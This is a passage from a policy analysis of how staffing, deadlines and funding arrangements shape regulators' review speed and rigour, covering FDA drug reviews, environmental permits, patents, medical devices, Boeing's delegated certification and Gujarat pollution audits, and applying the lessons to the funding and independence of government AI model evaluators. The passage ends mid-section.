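The deadlines may have made approved drugs less safe. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. Those approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, undergo manufacturing changes or receive new warnings. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that many approvals came just before the deadline.

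The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that he and his co-authors had missed four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, but said the FDA had missed many too. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the original article had severe safety problems in 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others, and the corrected rates were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226.

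The correction reduced the gap from almost fivefold to threefold. The argument depended on few cases, about 13 drugs in one group (15% of 88) and about 11 in the other (5% of 226), so four or five missing warnings noticeably change the size of the gap.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) used a longer record, covering 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They first tested whether the deadlines had changed the FDA's timing. For priority drugs after the Act, the chance that a pending application would win approval was about eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth, and it dropped steeply afterwards. Approvals of standard drugs clustered at twelve months while that was the deadline, then at ten months once the deadline was shortened to ten. There were no similar clusters at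 those points before the Act, so the deadlines almost certainly caused them.

They then looked at safety in 337 drugs from the years after the Act. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. The second figure is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare. They suggest haste at the end of the review as a possible cause. FDA staff had told government inspectors in 2003 that they were rushing to finish the wording of drug labels, and the agency was less likely to consult its outside advisers before approving a drug once it had deadlines.

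However, the drugs the FDA approves at the last minute are not a random sample. A drug that is difficult to review might both keep reviewers busy until the deadline and cause more harm once it is on sale. The 2011 analysis allowed for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience, and a supplementary test compared drugs that were similar in other respects. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the drugs may still have differed in ways they could not observe.

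The comparison also covers only drugs reviewed after 1992, so it is not evidence that the Act made American drugs less safe overall. Berndt and colleagues cite a count by Congress's auditors in which 3.10% of drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, against 3.47% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. The FDA's own figures, for slightly different years, were 2.5% and 2.6%. There were too few withdrawals for either count to show a modest change in either direction. If the harm near deadlines is real, the deadlines themselves probably cause it, and extra reviewers ought to reduce it because fewer decisions would be left until the last minute.

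### Forests and permits

Environmental review in the United States works in a similar way. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, a federal agency must consider a project's environmental effects before approving it. Routine projects qualify for a brief check, others need an "environmental assessment", and those likely to cause significant harm need a full "environmental impact statement". The White House's Council on Environmental Quality (2020) found in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines* that the full statements agencies finished between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years.

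*Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation* (Ruple, Pleune and Heiny, 2022) examined about 41,000 decisions that the US Forest Service made between 2004 and 2020. Lighter forms of review were often no quicker than more detailed ones, which is evidence against many critics' assumption that environmental reviews take so long because the law demands too much analysis. The paper attributes much of the delay to thin budgets, staff turnover, applicants who were slow to supply information, and the requirements of other laws.

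The Forest Service had lost capacity. In *The Rising Cost of Wildfire Operations* (2015), it reported that firefighting had grown from 16% of its budget in 1995 to more than half in 2015, and that it had cut its other staff by 39% since 1998. These staff include the biologists and planners who carry out environmental reviews. When one of them leaves halfway through a project, the replacement has to learn the case, which delays the review.

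Still, the link between staffing and delay is less firm here than for drugs. The Forest Service's project records include dates and types of review, but not how many people worked on each review. The case for understaffing therefore relies heavily on the accounts of officials and auditors, and there is no equivalent of the 3.3 months per hundred staff. More reviewers also wouldn't help with some of the listed causes, such as waiting for a mining company's survey.

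### Fewer staff and shorter deadlines

In 2025 the US government began reducing FDA staff while demanding faster reviews, nearly the opposite of the 1992 bargain. In March the health department said it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA but spare drug reviewers. Within weeks lawyers were warning clients about delays. The FDA Law Blog's *Reports Document FDA Review Delays* (2025) advised companies to allow more time even for a strong application, especially if it involved an advisory committee or an inspection.

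The cuts also made the FDA more dependent on companies' fees, which already paid for 69% of its budget for conventional drugs in 2024. *Yale experts urge reforming* (Hayes, 2025) reports that health policy researchers at Yale thought the agency needed this money to keep enough reviewers after the layoffs. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, wanted lower fees. The current fee programme expires at the end of September 2027.

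Meanwhile, the agency tried other ways to speed up reviews. In June 2025 it gave its staff an AI model called Elsa to help them meet tighter timelines, and by March 2026 it was offering cash bonuses for faster reviews, as Fortune (2026) reported. Critics worried that the agency would sacrifice public health for better statistics.

The staff cuts are not yet a good test of how staffing affects review times. The early reports of delay concern particular applications and give no average. If average review times had held steady, it could have meant either that the lost staff did not matter or that AI and bonuses made up for them. Also, at least officially, the staff who were cut were not reviewers. Reviewers may well work more slowly without the colleagues who schedule meetings and arrange inspections, but we can't use the 2003 estimate to work out how much more slowly.

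In April 2025 the Interior Department announced emergency procedures for energy and mining projects that allow about 14 days for an environmental assessment and 28 for a full impact statement. The next month it completed its assessment of Velvet-Wood, a uranium and vanadium mine in Utah, in 11 days. The department was losing staff at the time, so extra staff cannot explain the speed. An agency that decides how much to examine can finish sooner by examining less, or by putting a favoured project ahead of the others.

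Congress came closer to the 1992 model in its tax and spending law of July 2025. Under that law, a company can pay 125% of the expected cost of its environmental review, and the agency then has six months to finish an assessment or a year to finish a full statement. The law's chance of repeating the FDA's success depends partly on whether agencies can use the money to add reviewers. Without them, agencies could rush reviews as the deadline approaches, as the FDA did, or miss the deadline, as happened with the 180-day target.

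### A gate that already existed

In both systems, the law required review long before anyone tried to speed it up. A company could not sell a new drug, and a timber firm could not log a national forest, until the government had finished its review. Each month saved in review could therefore bring the project forward by a month. Federal law had required FDA clearance for new drugs since 1938. In 1992, Congress added funding for the reviews and target times for completing them.

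Neither AISI nor its American counterpart requires developers to wait for approval before releasing a model, so the FDA's experience is a better guide for a country that already makes developers wait for an overloaded evaluator. If a new law created both the evaluators and the wait, developers who would otherwise have released their models at once would be delayed by a median of 9.9 months, even if the evaluators worked as fast as the FDA did after two decades of fees.

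## Does quicker review bring in more projects?

Faster review may also lead companies to start work on more drugs, because income that arrives earlier is worth more. Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues (2019), in *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D*, put the drug industry's cost of capital at 11% a year. At that rate, a year's delay makes the same income worth about 10% less, which could be enough to make a company drop a doubtful project.

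### Research on new drugs

*An exploratory study of FDA new drug review times* (Vernon, Golec and colleagues, 2009) examined research spending by seven large American drug companies from 1990 to 1999, when user fees brought review times down. After allowing for profits and cash flow, it estimated that a 10% cut in approval times raised research spending by 1.4–2.0%. It calculated that the Prescription Drug User Fee Act added 5.0–7.2% to the seven companies' research spending in the 1990s, or $3.2–4.6 billion in 2005 dollars.

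Chorniy and colleagues count only nine observations behind that estimate, because Vernon and colleagues used the FDA's average approval time for each year, which was the same for every company. Anything else that encouraged drug research while approval times were falling, such as advances in biology, could have produced the same pattern.

Chorniy and colleagues compared drug development across diseases rather than over time. They measured how long the FDA took to review 171 drugs it approved between 1999 and 2005, then counted the drugs in human trials or under review in 2006. Their data covered 216 disease categories, with an average of 9.6 drugs in each. About three more months of review was associated with one fewer drug in development. The journal version, *Regulatory review time and pharmaceutical research and development* (2021), gives the same figure.

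The main threat to this result is that a difficult disease could both lengthen reviews and discourage companies. Chorniy and colleagues tried to allow for difficulty by counting the pages in the FDA's review documents, and for medical importance by including deaths, illness and priority status. The effect remained, but these measures are crude. The FDA's cancer division took under 200 days on average, according to a study they cite, while its neurology division took nearly 600, and four of the five busiest disease categories in their table were cancers. But companies may have chosen cancer because the science was promising, and the FDA may have reviewed cancer drugs quickly because the patients were dying.

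Healthcare Economist (2020) also objects that drugs typically take more than ten years to develop, so companies must have started many of the drugs in the 2006 count before the FDA carried out the reviews in the study. Those reviews could still have influenced which drugs companies kept in trials, but they had less chance to affect which ones companies started.

The comparison between diseases also gives a larger estimate. A 10% longer review goes with about 6% fewer drugs in an average category, more than three times the effect that Vernon and colleagues found on spending. Companies moving their research between diseases could explain some of the gap. If slow reviews of neurological drugs push a company into cancer research, a comparison between diseases will show a large effect even though the company does as much research as before.

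### China's trial applications

China made a bigger and more sudden change. Its drug regulator received 8,868 applications in 2014, finished 5,261, and ended the year with a backlog of 18,597. A company that wanted to test a new drug on people waited about 500 days for permission. In 2015 the regulator followed the American example and used fees from applicants to hire reviewers. It had about 70 reviewers when the reform began and about 800 by 2018. By 2021 the average wait was under 100 days.

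The wait fell much further for some kinds of drug than for others. *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2023) used those differences across 109 drug categories to estimate the effect on new projects. Before the reform, applications to start trials followed much the same trend in the categories whose waits later fell most as in the rest. By 2018–21, an additional cut of 227 days was associated with 68% more applications, or 51% more after adjusting for differences between the categories. The paper reports these percentages, but its formula is exponential, so the increases would strictly be about 97% and 67%.

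Firms founded after the reform began accounted for about half of the increase. The share of applications that led to registered trials rose from 61% to 79%, which suggests that companies were not filing just to reserve a place. Within each category, the drugs were no more original than before, judged by whether they worked on a biological target new to the American drug register. But the new firms were more likely to try new targets, so the industry as a whole became more original.

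Besides hiring, the regulator created a fast track for valuable drugs, published its criteria and raised the penalties for faked data, and Jia and colleagues do not try to separate the effects. Companies could have moved between categories here too. The total number of applications did rise, from an average of 509 a year in 2011–14 to 1,087 a year in 2015–21, but Chinese drug research was growing fast anyway.

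### Lighter review of medical devices

A government can also make review quicker by asking for less evidence. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices generally need approval based on clinical evidence, while the maker of a Class II device typically has to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, getting through the FDA's process cost an average of $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device.

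Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 established types of device that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. He compared them with similar devices, devices that treat related conditions, and devices that the FDA reclassified later. Before the move, each type had about eight patents and one new device submission a year. Patents and submissions then rose by 140–337%, depending on the comparison. The number of companies new to the FDA entering each type rose from about one every ten years to about seven.

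Submissions jumped immediately, partly because companies could bring out designs they had put aside or already sold in Europe. Patents rose gradually over several years, which is better evidence of new research. Rogers checked whether similar types of device lost patents to the reclassified ones and found no sign of it, so the extra work was probably not just moved from elsewhere. The least experienced companies increased their submissions by about 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%.

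The move from Class II to Class I, where a company generally just registers its factory, had a weaker effect. Patents rose by 62%, but the increase was not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison.

Neither change isolates the effect of speed, because a company whose device moves to a lighter class gets an answer sooner but also has less evidence to collect. Rogers's results cannot separate the two effects. The FDA also picked devices it thought were ready for lighter review. Matthew Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, argues that the 12 were so unlike other Class III devices that the results probably don't apply to the rest.

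The safety results are harder to interpret. After the move to Class II, Rogers found no consistent change in reports of deaths and serious injuries, although his preferred comparison suggested more hospitalisations. After the move to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61–71%. Rogers attributes this to the risk of lawsuits, which gave companies more reason to prevent injuries once they lost a legal defence that came with FDA clearance. In 2015, the FDA deregulated a group of devices whose makers had already lost that defence, and safety did not improve.

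Fiedler points out that the FDA's injury database began to include new kinds of reports between 1991 and 1996, which makes the years before and after deregulation hard to compare. Rogers found a similar fall for 15 device types using data that start in 1996, but these data cover little time before the devices changed class.

In Rogers's estimates, the share of reports that were serious tended to rise after a move to Class II for device types less than about 30 years old, and to fall for older ones. Frontier AI models are far younger than that, so his results give little support to the idea that lighter review of them would be safe.

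### Going first

Companies may also avoid a review because they can't tell what the reviewer will want. Ariel Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than those that followed. She estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. The FDA shortened reviews by publishing objective guidelines, whereas the novelty of the technology had little effect on their length.

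Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that this delay makes smaller companies less likely to go first. A reviewer that wants more newcomers might therefore do better to spend some of its money on writing down its requirements, rather than all of it on examiners. That would be harder for an AI evaluator, whose tests have to change as models improve. Many of its reviews would be the first of their kind.

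Slow review can also lead a company to launch a product elsewhere without cancelling the project. Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026) report in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* that European certificates for medical devices take a median of about 19–22 months under rules adopted in 2017. They cite surveys in which manufacturers report moving first approvals and launches out of the EU. Europe would then get fewer new devices, or get them later, even if companies developed as many as before.

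### Rejected applications that return

A reviewer's own decisions can add to its caseload. When an examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issues a "final" rejection, the applicant can pay for a "request for continued examination", and the examiner then has to review the same invention again.

A few more rejections can lengthen the wait considerably. Suppose developers need approval from an AI evaluator that can finish 16 reviews a year and receives ten new models. If it rejects one submission in five and every rejected model is resubmitted, it has 12.5 reviews to do each year. By the queue formula, each takes 3.4 months on average, including the wait. If it rejects one in three, it has 15 reviews to do and each takes a year on average, although the number of new models is still ten.

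USPTO's *2025 Agency Financial Report* records that the patent office's backlog of unexamined applications grew from 576,103 in 2020 to 837,928 in January 2025. These totals understate examiners' workload because they leave out repeat requests, which involve applications an examiner has already seen. They also can't show how much of the growth occurred because examiners were busy with repeats.

By 6 April 2026 the backlog had fallen to 776,995. USPTO announced that, for the first time in nearly a decade, examiners had given more first decisions that fiscal year than the office had received new applications. The office aimed to reduce the backlog to about 688,000 by the end of September, a further drop of about 89,000 in under six months.

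Yet the average wait for a first decision rose from 20.5 months in January 2025 to 22.2 in February 2026, according to testimony by USPTO's director (USPTO 2026). The average time to a final outcome rose from 26.2 months to 27.9. One likely reason is that the second average covers applications that have just reached an outcome, according to USPTO's *Patents data at a glance*, so clearing old cases pushes it up. A reviewer with new funding could therefore look slower for a year or two while it was clearing its backlog.

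Repeat reviews could be common in AI, because a developer that retrains a model to fix a fault may have to submit it again. If each significant update to a released model also needed a new review, adding reviewers might mostly lead to more repeat reviews, with no increase in the number of new models.

### Using a model before its release

Unlike a drug company with an unapproved drug, an AI developer can immediately use a finished model internally to write software, run experiments or produce training data for the next model. A review requirement that covers only release therefore delays only part of what the developer gains from the model.

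Suppose a model is worth $1 billion to its developer, with $600 million coming from customers and $400 million from internal use. At the drug industry's rate of 11% a year, a three-month wait would cost the developer about $15 million. If all of the value came from customers, the same wait would cost about $26 million. Both losses are small compared with the model's value, so shortening the wait would give the developer little extra reason to build it.

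This calculation leaves out competition, which could make the loss much larger. A model may be out of date within months, so a developer that has to wait while its rivals release freely could lose a large part of its sales. If every developer waits equally long, each model still gets its usual time on sale before a better one replaces it, and the loss is closer to the $15 million.

Waiting might even speed up a rich developer's research, because the developer can use computing power for experiments until the model goes on sale and needs that power to serve customers. Newcomers responded strongly in China and in the medical device industry, and quicker review of AI could likewise bring in more small companies. Few of them could afford to build a frontier model, so the number of releases might rise without the leading companies training models much faster.

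The effect of review also depends on when it is required. Chinese companies needed permission before they could begin human trials, so the backlog held up the research itself. A government could similarly require review before a developer trains a model or uses it internally. The developer would then get no benefit from the model while it waited, and an overloaded evaluator could directly slow training and internal research.

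## Does it matter who pays the reviewer?

Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA's staff numbers affected its review times far more than the source of its funding did. But the payer may also influence a reviewer's verdicts, and a faulty product that passes may have to come off the market later.

Reviewers get their money in four main ways, which reward different things:

| Who pays | What brings the reviewer more money | Likely effect on time in review |
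|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | Pleasing the politicians who set its budget | Waits grow if the caseload rises and the budget does not |
| The organisations under review, through fees set by law | More cases and, under some fee schedules, more approvals | Waits grow less, because income rises with the caseload |
| The organisation under review, which hires the reviewer itself | Repeat business | Reviews are quick, because a slow or strict reviewer loses clients |
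| Donors | Work that donors value | Depends on the grant, which may favour new research over routine tests |

Public and donor funding can also create conflicts of interest, though it seems less likely to because taxpayers and most donors have no product waiting for approval. Politicians may strongly prefer a particular verdict, and some donors have money at stake. For example, Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and also funds AI safety organisations.

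### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on direct payment comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its most polluting factories have had to commission a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 factories (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

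Under the old system, plants reported paying about $480 for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the experiment, cost roughly $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues put about half of the plants under new rules for two years. They randomly assigned each one an auditor, who was paid a flat $900 from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter earned $700 per audit and the most accurate half earned $1,050.

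At plants under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of readings for soot and dust were above the legal limit. The engineers who checked found that 59% were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings at these plants falsely showed that the plant was within the law. The new rules cut false reports of this kind by about 80%.

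Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more violations under the new ones. Higher pay alone can't explain it either, because doing the work properly cost an auditor about $520 more per plant than skipping it, and the fee was only about $420 higher.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules emitted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Part of that gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues limit those plants' influence, the gap falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

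Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than 10 times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The plants probably did not cut pollution by producing less, since they discharged as much wastewater as before, but the experiment did not measure their output. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new rules cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, although their estimate included only part of the cost of cutting pollution.

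Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Random assignment alone might have achieved little, because a plant could still have bribed its auditor. The bonus works much like the better payment scheme in Bova and colleagues' model of AI evaluators, in which the government takes back an evaluator's fee if it missed something. Both schemes depend on someone else checking the reviewer's work.

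That would be harder in AI. Two engineers can measure the same chimney with the same instruments, but an evaluator's findings about a model depend on the prompts and software tools the evaluator uses and how long the testing lasts. Two honest evaluators could disagree, and a bonus for agreeing might encourage both to run the same easy tests. There are also few qualified evaluators to choose from at random, and each would need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in industries where auditors face that problem.

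Gujarat's regulator could also shut a factory down. An honest report about an AI model would have less effect on the developer if nobody could act on it.

### Fees for saying yes

Even when the law prevents a company from choosing its reviewer, the reviewer can still earn more by approving the company's work. Until 1991, fees covered about half of the US patent office's costs. Congress then raised the fees by roughly 70% and made the office rely on them almost entirely. An applicant pays an examination fee when it applies. If the office grants the patent, the applicant also pays an issuance fee and later three renewal fees to keep the patent in force.

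*Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2013) reports that the patent office spent about $3,600 examining an average application in 2011. A large company paid $1,090 for the examination, so the office lost about $2,500 on it. If the office granted the patent, it collected another $1,510 immediately and up to $7,570 in renewal fees over the next twelve years, at almost no further cost. Many owners let their patents lapse, but at the average renewal rates in the data, a grant to a large company would still have brought in about $5,700. Small companies, individuals and non-profits paid half as much.

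To find out whether the office acted on this incentive, Frakes and Wasserman obtained its records for 1983 to 2010. They compared grant rates across 37 fields of technology, rather than just before and after 1991, because the quality of applications may have changed over time. Renewal rates differed between fields. About 94% of semiconductor patents survived their first renewal, for example, compared with 62% of patents on amusement devices. If money influenced the office, its grant rate should have risen more after 1991 in fields where owners usually renewed.

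That is what they found. When one field's renewal rate was 10 percentage points higher than another's, its grant rate rose 5.9 points relative to the other's. The grant rate for large companies rose 6.4 points relative to the rate for small applicants. These are sizeable effects for an office that granted about 70% of the applications it decided.

The office favoured profitable patents less when it could not keep all of its fees. In years when Congress diverted some of them to other programmes, the gap between two such fields was about 3.4 points, compared with 10.5 in other years. The gap also roughly halved when the office's finances were 25% better than average. This second result is less certain. It became statistically unclear once Frakes and Wasserman also accounted for the diverted fees, although a similar result for large and small applicants held up.

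They conclude that the office bends its standards when it is short of money, rather than always trying to enlarge its budget as Niskanen's theory would predict. Their method assumes that nothing else favoured the high-renewal fields after 1991. The two kinds of field had not begun to diverge before then, which supports the assumption. But a comparison between fields can't show how many extra patents the office granted in total.

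A shortage of money also affected which applicants waited. *The Failed Promise of User Fees* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) found that the patent office made up for shortfalls by granting more patents in some technologies, examining applications in those fields sooner, or both.

*Promoting the Useful Arts*, Wasserman's (2019) testimony to a Senate subcommittee, proposed an examination fee that covered the full cost of examination, and no issuance fee. Renewal fees would remain, but the patent office's budget would no longer depend on them. Wasserman also wanted examiners to have more time. They spent an average of 19 hours on an application, and they have to grant the patent unless they can explain what is wrong with it. As examiners rise from a junior grade to a senior one, their time per application halves and their grant rates increase by 13–29%.

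An AI evaluator could end up in the same position if the law funded it from a levy on sales of the models it had passed. Charging a fee on submission, whatever the result, would avoid this. But the fee would have to cover the whole cost of the review, or each new model would leave the evaluator with less money.

### Boeing's in-house inspectors

Payment is most direct when the reviewers are the company's own employees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it has long delegated some of the work to manufacturers. Since 2009, a unit of Boeing employees has checked on the FAA's behalf that the company's designs meet the safety rules. Boeing pays and manages them, so they are not independent reviewers, although the FAA relies on their findings.

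This arrangement is attractive because it adds review capacity. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself.

Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in 2012, while trying to catch up with a new Airbus model. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017.

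The aircraft had new flight-control software, called MCAS, which could push its nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know. A House of Representatives committee later published a 2016 survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees doing the FAA's work said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

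MCAS contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. US airlines could not fly the 737 MAX for 20 months. Boeing stopped building it for about four months and put its direct costs at around $20 billion. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020, and later versions of the MAX took much longer to certify. Boeing had expected to deliver the MAX 7 in 2019, but the FAA had not certified it by the end of 2025, partly because of a separate problem with the engines' anti-ice system.

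Nobody knows how much time delegation saved on the original aircraft. It would have had to save more than 20 months to make up for the grounding, which is a lot for a certification that took about five years. But one disaster is a poor guide to the average. If delegation saved six months on every new type of aircraft, it would still save time overall unless more than three in ten types were grounded for this long. The 346 deaths are a better argument against delegation than the lost time.

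The FAA's own engineers might also have missed the fault. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had misled the agency about MCAS. Paying for more government reviewers would not have helped much if Boeing had kept the same information from them.

### A say in the goals

As Wasserman points out, the FDA gets no extra fee for approving a drug, so it does not have the patent office's problem. But drug companies have another way to influence it, because their fees come up for renewal every five years. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* describes how the agency and the industry negotiate behind closed doors over the use of the money, then send Congress a letter setting out what they agreed. Since 2003 the FDA has also had to hold separate meetings with patients, consumer groups and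 other members of the public during the talks.

The drug industry's bargaining position has grown stronger. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites figures from the news organisation ProPublica that companies paid for 27% of the FDA's drug review budget in 1993 and 75% in 2017. Both sides still have good reason to settle, because letting the fees lapse would hurt the agency and also delay companies' drug applications.

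Companies have mainly bought faster reviews. The letters contain the review deadlines, and for its first ten years the programme barred the FDA from spending fees on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale, so the money enlarged the part of the agency that decides on applications. Congress loosened the restriction in 2002 and again in 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx was found to cause heart attacks. Patients also wanted faster approval in 1992, so the deadlines don't show that the industry imposed its wishes on everyone else.

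Companies may also influence individual reviewers who hope to work for them later. In one study, 15 of 55 FDA reviewers of blood and cancer drugs later worked or consulted for the industry. This is not evidence that they were lenient. Taxpayer funding would not remove the temptation, and might add to it if government salaries fell further behind those in industry. AI evaluators have the same problem, since the companies they test are the most likely to hire their staff.

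User fees for AI evaluation would probably lead to similar bargaining. A handful of developers would pay most of the fees and would know how much money the evaluator needed. They would probably ask for short deadlines and might also seek limits on which tests the evaluator could run.

### Who pays AI evaluators?

AI evaluators outside government differ in whose money they accept. METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free model access and computing credits. Irregular, a private security company, sells testing to developers including OpenAI and Anthropic.

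No experiment like the one in Gujarat has compared AI evaluators paid by different parties. A developer that hires its own evaluator may get a more lenient report, but it may also give that evaluator better access. An evaluator's reputation also matters more when a few well-known firms do most of the work. Duflo and colleagues accept that such markets give auditors better incentives, but add that even highly concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reports reliable without oversight.

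*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund much like Gujarat's pool. Each leading developer might pay in 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10–50 million. Two companies paying $50 million each would together contribute more than AISI's annual budget. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would have to rotate between developers and could use a protected channel to report attempts to interfere with their work.

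Under this plan, no single developer could dismiss an evaluator for writing a critical report. Developers as a group would still have power over the fund if their payments were voluntary, because they could all pay less the following year. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, to set up the fund and provide its first money. A compulsory levy would be safer but would need a law. The plan also lacks Gujarat's repeat checks, and without them a lazy evaluator could collect the same fee as a careful one.

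The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes funding review without any money from developers. It responds to a June 2026 executive order under which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets a classified threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities and decides which models cross it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners.

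The proposal would bring in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These are outside laboratories that work mainly for government sponsors. Their contracts restrict other work, so they do not depend on developers for income. The Federation concedes that another assessor would take extra time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

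These centres would be independent of developers but less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays for much of their work. A centre that repeatedly told the NSA it had misjudged a model would be criticising part of its main customer.

### CAISSI and the White House

The American government's own evaluator, CAISSI, depends on politicians for more than its budget. In November 2026 AP reported, citing two unnamed former government officials, that officials at the centre, which is part of the Commerce Department, had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

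Critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or change or tone down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. The centre is badly placed to resist such pressure. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre no longer published its reports.

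Defenders of the arrangement say that working closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps better funded. This argument has some merit. CAISSI had little say when the government restricted or delayed models in 2026. If the White House is going to make such decisions anyway, it may make better ones with the centre's test results. The old reporting line also gave the centre limited protection, because the Commerce Department is part of the president's administration.

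AP gave no example of the White House changing a finding, and the centre had stopped publishing months before the new arrangement became public. But interference is harder to detect when the centre doesn't publish, because outsiders can't compare what it found with what the government did.

Political control could speed up or slow down releases. A White House that wanted American companies to stay ahead could press the centre to finish early or keep a bad result quiet. If it was in a dispute with a developer, it could use the same result to justify delaying a model. More money for the centre would not determine which of these happened. As long as the centre's reports stay secret, they can't help customers decide whether to adopt a model.

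## Does paying for the defence slow prosecutions?

In criminal courts, the government employs prosecutors to win convictions and also pays for a lawyer to oppose them when the accused person can't afford one. Los Angeles County opened the first public defender's office in the United States in 1914, so criminal defence is probably the oldest large example of a state funding the opponents of its own work.

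The US Supreme Court required this funding for serious charges in *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963). Clarence Gideon had defended himself against a charge of breaking into a Florida poolroom and was sentenced to five years in prison. At his second trial he had a lawyer, and the jury acquitted him. *Poor People Lose* (Butler, 2013) cites a figure that about 80% of people charged with crimes in the United States are poor. Publicly paid lawyers therefore take part in most prosecutions.

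Few cases go to trial, which may be why paying for the defence has not drastically slowed the courts. The Supreme Court noted in 2012 that guilty pleas produced 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state ones. A plea hearing can take minutes, while a trial can take days or weeks. Chief Justice Warren Burger said in 1970 that if pleas fell from 90% of cases to 80%, the courts would need twice as many judges and courtrooms.

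Defendants could in theory bring the system to a halt by all demanding trials, as the lawyer Michelle Alexander discussed in the *New York Times* in 2012, but each of them would be taking a large personal risk. Kentucky prosecutors accused Paul Hayes of passing a forged cheque for $88.30 and offered to recommend five years in prison if he pleaded guilty. He refused, so they charged him as a repeat offender, and he got a life sentence. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1978. Defenders have to advise each client individually, and for most clients the best advice is to bargain.

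### Murder cases in Philadelphia

A better lawyer may even produce more guilty pleas. From April 1993, a court clerk in Philadelphia assigned every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer to the Defender Association, the city's non-profit public defender. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) used this system to compare the outcomes of 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

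Many defendants later changed lawyers, sometimes because the Defender Association had already represented a witness. By an early hearing on the charges, 59% of those first assigned to a public defender had one, as did about 16% of the others. Defendants who switched may have had unusual cases, so Anderson and Heaton compared people by their first assignment and then scaled up the difference. For example, 26.2% of defendants first assigned to private lawyers got life sentences, against 19.5% of those first assigned to public defenders, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. The assignment raised the chance of having a public defender by 44 percentage points, so having one reduced the chance of a life sentence by 6.7 ÷ 0.44, or about 15 percentage points.

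Their preferred estimates also adjust for age, criminal record and the charges:

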